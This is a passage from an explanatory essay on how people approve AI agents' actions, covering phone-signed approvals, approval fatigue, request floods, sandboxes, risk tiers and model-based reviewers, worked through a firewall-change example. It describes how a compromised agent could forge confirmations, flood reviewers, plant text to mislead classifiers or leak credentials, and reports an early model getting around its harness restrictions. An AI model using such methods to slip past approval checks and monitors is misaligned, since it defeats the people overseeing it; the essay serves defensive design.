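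The prototype's main weakness is the phone's operating system, which draws the approval screen. If an attacker controlled it, the person could see one action while the phone signed another. With each approval, the service can ask an Android phone for fresh evidence that it started with an unmodified operating system, but this cannot reveal a compromise since the last restart. Apple offers no equivalent check, and on an iPhone the service has to rely on the app's report that a scan is required.

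Android once had a better solution, in which secure hardware displayed the request and signed a record of what it had displayed. Google deprecated the feature because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. Breckenridge and colleagues want phone makers to bring back something similar.

### Whether a second device helps

Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on a phone with a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. The few differences all came from the "allow similar" option, which only the phone version offered, so the phone itself added nothing measurable. This seems to contradict Breckenridge and colleagues' first theorem, but the two papers assume different degrees of compromise.

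In Kodathala and colleagues' experiment, the simulated attacker never controlled the computer's display, so the agent already could not tamper with a confirmation there. In Breckenridge and colleagues' model, the agent also controls the display and can forge any confirmation shown on it. Kodathala and colleagues accept this point. They base their case for the phone on their threat model and formal proofs, and report the experiment as a negative result.

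The right assumption depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on a remote server and cannot reach the reviewer's computer, a trusted confirmation on that computer may be enough. But if a coding agent can run commands on a programmer's own machine, any confirmation there is a signal between programs on a machine the agent may be able to take over. Sandboxing reduces this risk but has failed before. Breckenridge and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly got around restrictions in the software that ran them.

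The incident agent presumably runs on a company server, so the engineer's laptop may be safe from it. The phone is still useful if the company wants a signature that an auditor or insurer can check. The phone would add little if the agent could change the gateway's settings or approve requests through an email account it can read.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the engineer's phone signed this particular change. If the phone and the approval page are trustworthy, it also proves that she saw the change and approved it, but neither design can show that she understood it. Kodathala and colleagues' main proofs assume that the person bases the decision on the trusted part of the card. When they dropped that assumption, the software found a case in which the person believed the agent's false explanation and approved a harmful action with a valid signature.

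Breckenridge and colleagues also exclude the question of whether people read requests or approve them automatically. They suggest regulators could use strong approvals as evidence of human oversight, but acknowledge that these approvals are not evidence of "due attention".

A strong method also makes it harder for a deceived reviewer to defend herself, because she cannot claim that the agent approved the change for her. The company could have the gateway include the results of its checks in the record her phone signs. Investigators could then see whether the screen had shown her a conflict over ticket 4411 or given her no reason to doubt the address.

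## Limiting how many decisions reach the reviewer

The engineer may look less closely at each request as she handles more of them, and her signed approval does not show how closely she looked. This decline in scrutiny is called approval fatigue. It differs from automation bias, which can affect even the first request of the day. A company can reduce fatigue by sending her fewer requests, but then something else has to decide the rest.

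### What approval rates show

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic believes that many users approve prompts by reflex. The acceptance rate alone can't show this, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which does not tire, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

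Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users push back when they read closely. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than for safety reasons.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

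This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in people supervising agents, but Anthropic published it while explaining why it was about to replace most of these prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Those who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

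Even early in a session, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. They missed more as they tired, but sending them fewer prompts would not have been enough.

Other evidence for fatigue is weaker. Yan cites research on the burden of repeated privacy notices and says only that consent fatigue may make further prompts less effective. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, presents the decline in scrutiny as a hypothesis for others to test.

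### Users who turn approval off

Too many prompts can also lead users to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent's actions run automatically, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt did not show the user what the command would do. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

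Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This approach may suit supervising a long coding task, where a mistake can take a while to do harm. It would not work for the firewall, because a change takes effect before anyone can interrupt the agent.

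### Floods of requests

An attacker can also overload the reviewer with requests. Some login systems send an approval prompt to the user's phone, and an attacker who can trigger these prompts may keep sending them until the user approves one.

A compromised agent can flood the reviewer with approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure flooding in seven agent runtimes, and none of the runtimes limited it. In five, a single model response could leave 20 requests waiting. Microsoft's toolkit accepted 50 requests and left any limit to the surrounding application.

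Suppose a reviewer carelessly approves 5% of harmful requests (an invented figure). As calculated earlier, the reviewer then has about a 64% chance of approving at least one of 20 independent harmful requests. If the system locks the agent out after three refusals, the agent gets only three attempts, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway has such a lockout. It also merges identical requests, allows one waiting request per session and three per user, and limits each session to six calls a minute. In their simulations, floods of requests succeeded every time without limits and 45 to 60% of the time with them. The approver was again a program with assumed error rates. If an approver misses one harmful request in five, at least one of three attempts will get through about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), which is close to the simulated results. A lockout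 reduces the number of attempts an attacker gets, but the reviewer still has to judge each one correctly.

The simulated floods stayed within one session. A company should apply the lockout to the agent's whole account, or the agent could start again in a new session. However, an outsider might trigger a lockout during a real outage, and a person would then have to finish the repair.

### When nobody answers

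A request without a time limit can leave the agent waiting indefinitely. When a request expires unanswered, the system should normally block the action, as AWS recommends. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could time the request for when nobody was watching, or bury it under others. The system should also count an expired request towards the lockout, so that the agent cannot keep resubmitting it until a tired reviewer picks it up.

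### Giving the agent less to ask about

Reducing what the agent can do removes some decisions. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and edit those in its workspace, but blocks network access by default. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84%. OpenAI similarly restricts network access in its own use of Codex. The agent can reach expected destinations, is blocked from unwanted ones and needs approval only for unfamiliar ones.

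These limits still apply when the person has been deceived. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a colleague playing an attacker supplied an employee with a prompt that looked like ordinary work. The employee gave it to Claude Code, which leaked credentials in 24 of 25 repeated trials. Because the request came from the user, a check against the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the leak.

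A limit can allow more than its designer intended. Anthropic had allowed connections to its own service, and an outside researcher showed that the service could be used to send files out. The company now considers allowing a destination to mean allowing everything reachable through it. The same caution applies to the firewall, where the tool could let a supplier's address reach one service instead of the whole network.

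### Risk tiers

For the remaining actions, AWS recommends tiers of approval. The agent can read without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or a separate channel. The tier depends on the kind of action, what it affects, and signals such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies.

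Fixed rules should set each request's tier, because planted text could cause a model to rate a request as low-risk, and the reviewer would then never see that request. AWS allows the use of a model's assessment if fixed rules check it afterwards. A simple way to do this is to let the model raise a request's tier but never lower it.

Tiers help only if they leave the right decisions with the reviewer. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about every action and 62% when it asked about none. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, but 25 of those percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. Weng found a similar trade-off with a trust list, which spared reviewers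 some prompts but let some abuses through without a prompt.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests adding a tier of actions that the agent may never take, and making mistakes reversible so that the reviewer does not have to catch them all beforehand. Reversal works for an edited file but not for data that has left the company. It also requires somebody to notice the mistake, and only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did.

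### Standing permissions

A reviewer who grants a standing permission, such as by choosing the "allow similar" option, approves later actions in advance. AWS advises companies to limit each permission to a specific command, form of input or resource, and to make it easy to audit and revoke. High-risk actions should not qualify, or should need renewed confirmation at set intervals. AWS opposes permissions that cover every action of a type, because they remove human oversight from all those actions.

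According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules allowed almost any code to run. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had let Codex run every command beginning with "python". Because Python is a general programming language, such a rule also allows almost any code to run, even though it looks narrow. Claude Code now ignores rules this broad while its automated reviewer is on.

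Approving a whole plan at once also reduces the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues describe how the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more closely than single commands. But the engineer could not tell from a plan to "restore the supplier's connection" which address the agent will add, so the firewall change still needs its own approval.

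### When a filter helps

A company can also filter requests automatically, sending only the suspicious ones to the reviewer and letting the rest run. The filter will miss some harmful requests that she might have caught, so the company needs to know whether she makes up for this by concentrating better with fewer requests to review.

An example with invented numbers shows how a filter could help. Suppose 73 harmful requests arrive in a year and a reviewer tired by routine requests catches half of them, so 36.5 get through. Now suppose a filter forwards 90% of the harmful requests, and the reviewer, who is rested because she sees so few requests, catches 90% of what reaches her. The filter misses 7.3 and she misses about 6.6 of the other 65.7, so about 14 get through.

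Let m be the share of harmful requests that the filter misses, t the share that a tired reviewer misses and r the share that a rested one misses. The filter reduces the number that get through if

m + (1 − m)r < t, which means m < (t − r) ÷ (1 − r)

With t = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the limit is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. If the filter misses more than that, the company would be better off leaving every decision to the tired reviewer.

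This result depends heavily on how much better a reviewer performs when rested. If a rested reviewer caught 60% instead of 90%, the filter could miss only about 17% before it lowered the overall catch rate. If rest made no difference, any miss would lower it.

A filter can miss more dangerous commands and still help when the existing review is very poor. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after many prompts. If a filter kept reviewers at the early rate, it could let through up to about 71% of dangerous commands before the result was worse than with no filter, because tired reviewers catch so few of them anyway.

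### Models as first reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review both use a language model for this first decision, but the model often decides in the person's place instead of forwarding the request. In auto mode, fixed rules allow the agent to read files and edit the project. A classifier model judges other actions, first with a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, then with a more careful check of anything the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually.

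Auto-review reviews only actions that would reach outside the sandbox. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 720 needed review. Auto-review refused seven, and the agent stopped to ask the user in only three cases.

The companies have published the following error rates for harmful actions:

| Reviewer | Test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
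| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

These results are all well below the 44% limit, but the companies measured their own products. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% covers three kinds of attack. It rises to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletions and altered data, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses minor. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate for auto mode well above 44% on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute this to a different workload and do not present it as contradicting Anthropic's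 figures.

The main advantage of these models is that they do not tire. Auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted. Their main weakness is that they may read the same planted text as the agent.

Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier, which reads only the user's messages and the proposed actions. The classifier was worse at catching actions the user had not authorised when it could also read the agent's explanations and tool results. This fits the result for the 15 model approvers, which caught far more attacks when they read a trusted card than when they read the agent's narration.

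The classifier then can't tell whether the agent looked up a value or made it up. No user has mentioned 203.0.113.24, so the classifier would probably block the firewall change, but it would also block a real supplier's new address. The outsider's claim can still reach the classifier if the agent copies it into the firewall tool's comment field, because the comment is part of the proposed action.

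Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent for the action. The engineer could make the same mistake with ticket 4411.

Resistance to planted text is harder to judge from the published tests. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode added. Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. OpenAI says its own testers misled Auto-review and warns against treating it as a guarantee of security.

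A person who checks what the model has allowed may also add less protection than a company expects. Anthropic's testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. The commands that got past the model seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Most of the actions the model blocks and sends to the reviewer will probably be harmless. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If five in every 10,000 actions were harmful (another invented number) and the model caught 83% of those, the reviewer would receive about four harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. That is few enough to check properly, but she could still get into the habit of approving them.

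Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include the firewall.

### Rules for the incident agent

The company could give its incident agent these rules:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | No approval needed |
| Restart a service on a fixed list | No approval needed, up to twice an hour; colleagues review the log the next day |
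| Allow an address that is in the supplier register | The on-call engineer approves |
| Allow an address that is not in the register | The on-call engineer and a colleague responsible for supplier access both approve, after calling the supplier |
| Allow a range of addresses or switch off the firewall | The agent has no tool for this |

Code that the agent cannot alter looks up the address and chooses the row, so the claim in the log cannot move the request to an easier row. Only one firewall request can wait at a time. Three refusals or expired requests lock the agent out of the firewall tool, and no standing permission can cover a new address.

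Under these rules, the engineer does not have to approve every log search and restart on the night of the outage. The request for 203.0.113.24 may be the only one she has to decide, and she has more time to call the supplier.
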